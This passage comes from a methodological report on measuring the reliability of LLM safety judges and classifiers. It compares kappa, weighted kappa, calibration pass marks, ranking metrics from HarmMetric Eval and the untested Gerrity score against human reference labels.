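Reporting kappa instead of F1 doesn't by itself solve these problems. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three language models with a human consensus on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer validates a delusion. The researchers preferred kappa to F1 because they consider it robust to class imbalance, but in Powers's simulations kappa fell by half when the balance of labels changed. Overall kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so an operator who cares mainly about delusions needs the kappa for that criterion.

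Weighting adds another way to misread the result. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, people checked a 5% sample of a language model's safety judgments. Weighting raised the average kappa from 0.64 to 0.67, and the kappa for misinformation from 0.59 to 0.71. The increase for misinformation shows that many of the disagreements in that category were between neighbouring labels. *IndicSafe* takes the higher scores as a sign that the judgments are "even more reliable", but both calculations used the same labels, so weighting didn't make the judge any better.

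*Beyond Omission* (2026) offers a better model. Its researchers studied how fully language models supply critical information in Bengali and English, and they set three pass marks for their automated judge before using it:

- an ordinal alpha of at least 0.80 on the graded items of information
- exact agreement on at least 90% of the critical items
- exact agreement on every safety check

On 30 calibration examples, the judge met the pass marks for information items but failed on safety checks, getting only 25 of 30 right. This version would have passed if the only requirement had been a single mark for ordinal agreement. The researchers traced each disagreement to a gap in the judge's instructions and revised them. The revised judge got 95 of 99 safety checks right but still failed.

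The researchers then reviewed the disputed items and changed six of the reference labels, all towards the judge's answer. Those six labels may well have been wrong, but a review of only the disputed items can't find cases where the judge's answer matches a wrong reference label. Part of the agreement measured afterwards therefore comes from the review itself.

### Ranking harmful answers above harmless ones

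An evaluator could avoid both weights and thresholds by checking only whether a judge puts answers in the right order. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for nearly 20 judges and metrics, using four harmful and eight harmless answers for each harmful request. The harmless answers were refusals, warnings, answers to an unrelated request, or answers that only repeated the request or promised help without giving any.

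A judge gets half a point for a request if its lowest score for a harmful answer is above its highest score for a refusal or warning. It gets another half point if the harmful answers also score above all the irrelevant and useless ones, or a quarter point if they tie. A yes/no judge that called everything except refusals and warnings harmful would therefore get 0.75, the same as the best existing language-model judge. A much older technique, which counts how many words from a known harmful answer reappear in the new one, scored highest at 0.823. It needs a known harmful answer to every request, which an operator screening live traffic doesn't have.

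A judge that grades answers from 1 to 5 gave an average of 4.66 to answers that only repeated the request and 4.01 to one group of truly harmful answers, so the less harmful answers got the higher grades. Computing quadratic kappa on a test set without such empty answers would not reveal this problem.

Yang and colleagues did not rank the four harmful answers against one another, though, so a judge that swapped minor and severe harm would get the same score. A ranking also doesn't test where each severity level begins. A judge that gave every harmless answer a 4 and every harmful answer a 5 would get a perfect score, but an operator who blocked everything at 4 or above would block every answer. The comparison is a useful check that a judge responds to harm at all, but it can't replace a contingency table built from graded reference labels.

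### No direct test of the Gerrity score

As of December 2026, no published evaluation of an AI safety classifier appears to use the Gerrity score or any other Gandin–Murphy score. The most similar score in use is Youden's J, the two-class Peirce score, which Collot and colleagues tested on simulated judges with yes/no labels. Arguments for or against using the graded versions in AI safety are therefore based on theory, worked examples and weather forecasting.

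Weather forecasting is an imperfect guide because its categories are usually less unevenly distributed than severity levels, and a gauge can confirm what happened. The scores calculated above for the July agent study add a little evidence, but they come from a test set with three items at the top severity level.

A developer could easily test whether the over-calling that Taggart and Loveday's theory predicts appears in practice, and whether the additional detections are worth the staff time. They would tune one classifier twice, once on the Gerrity score and once on weighted kappa, run both versions on the same fresh traffic, and compare how many severe items each version missed and how many hours staff spent on its false alarms.
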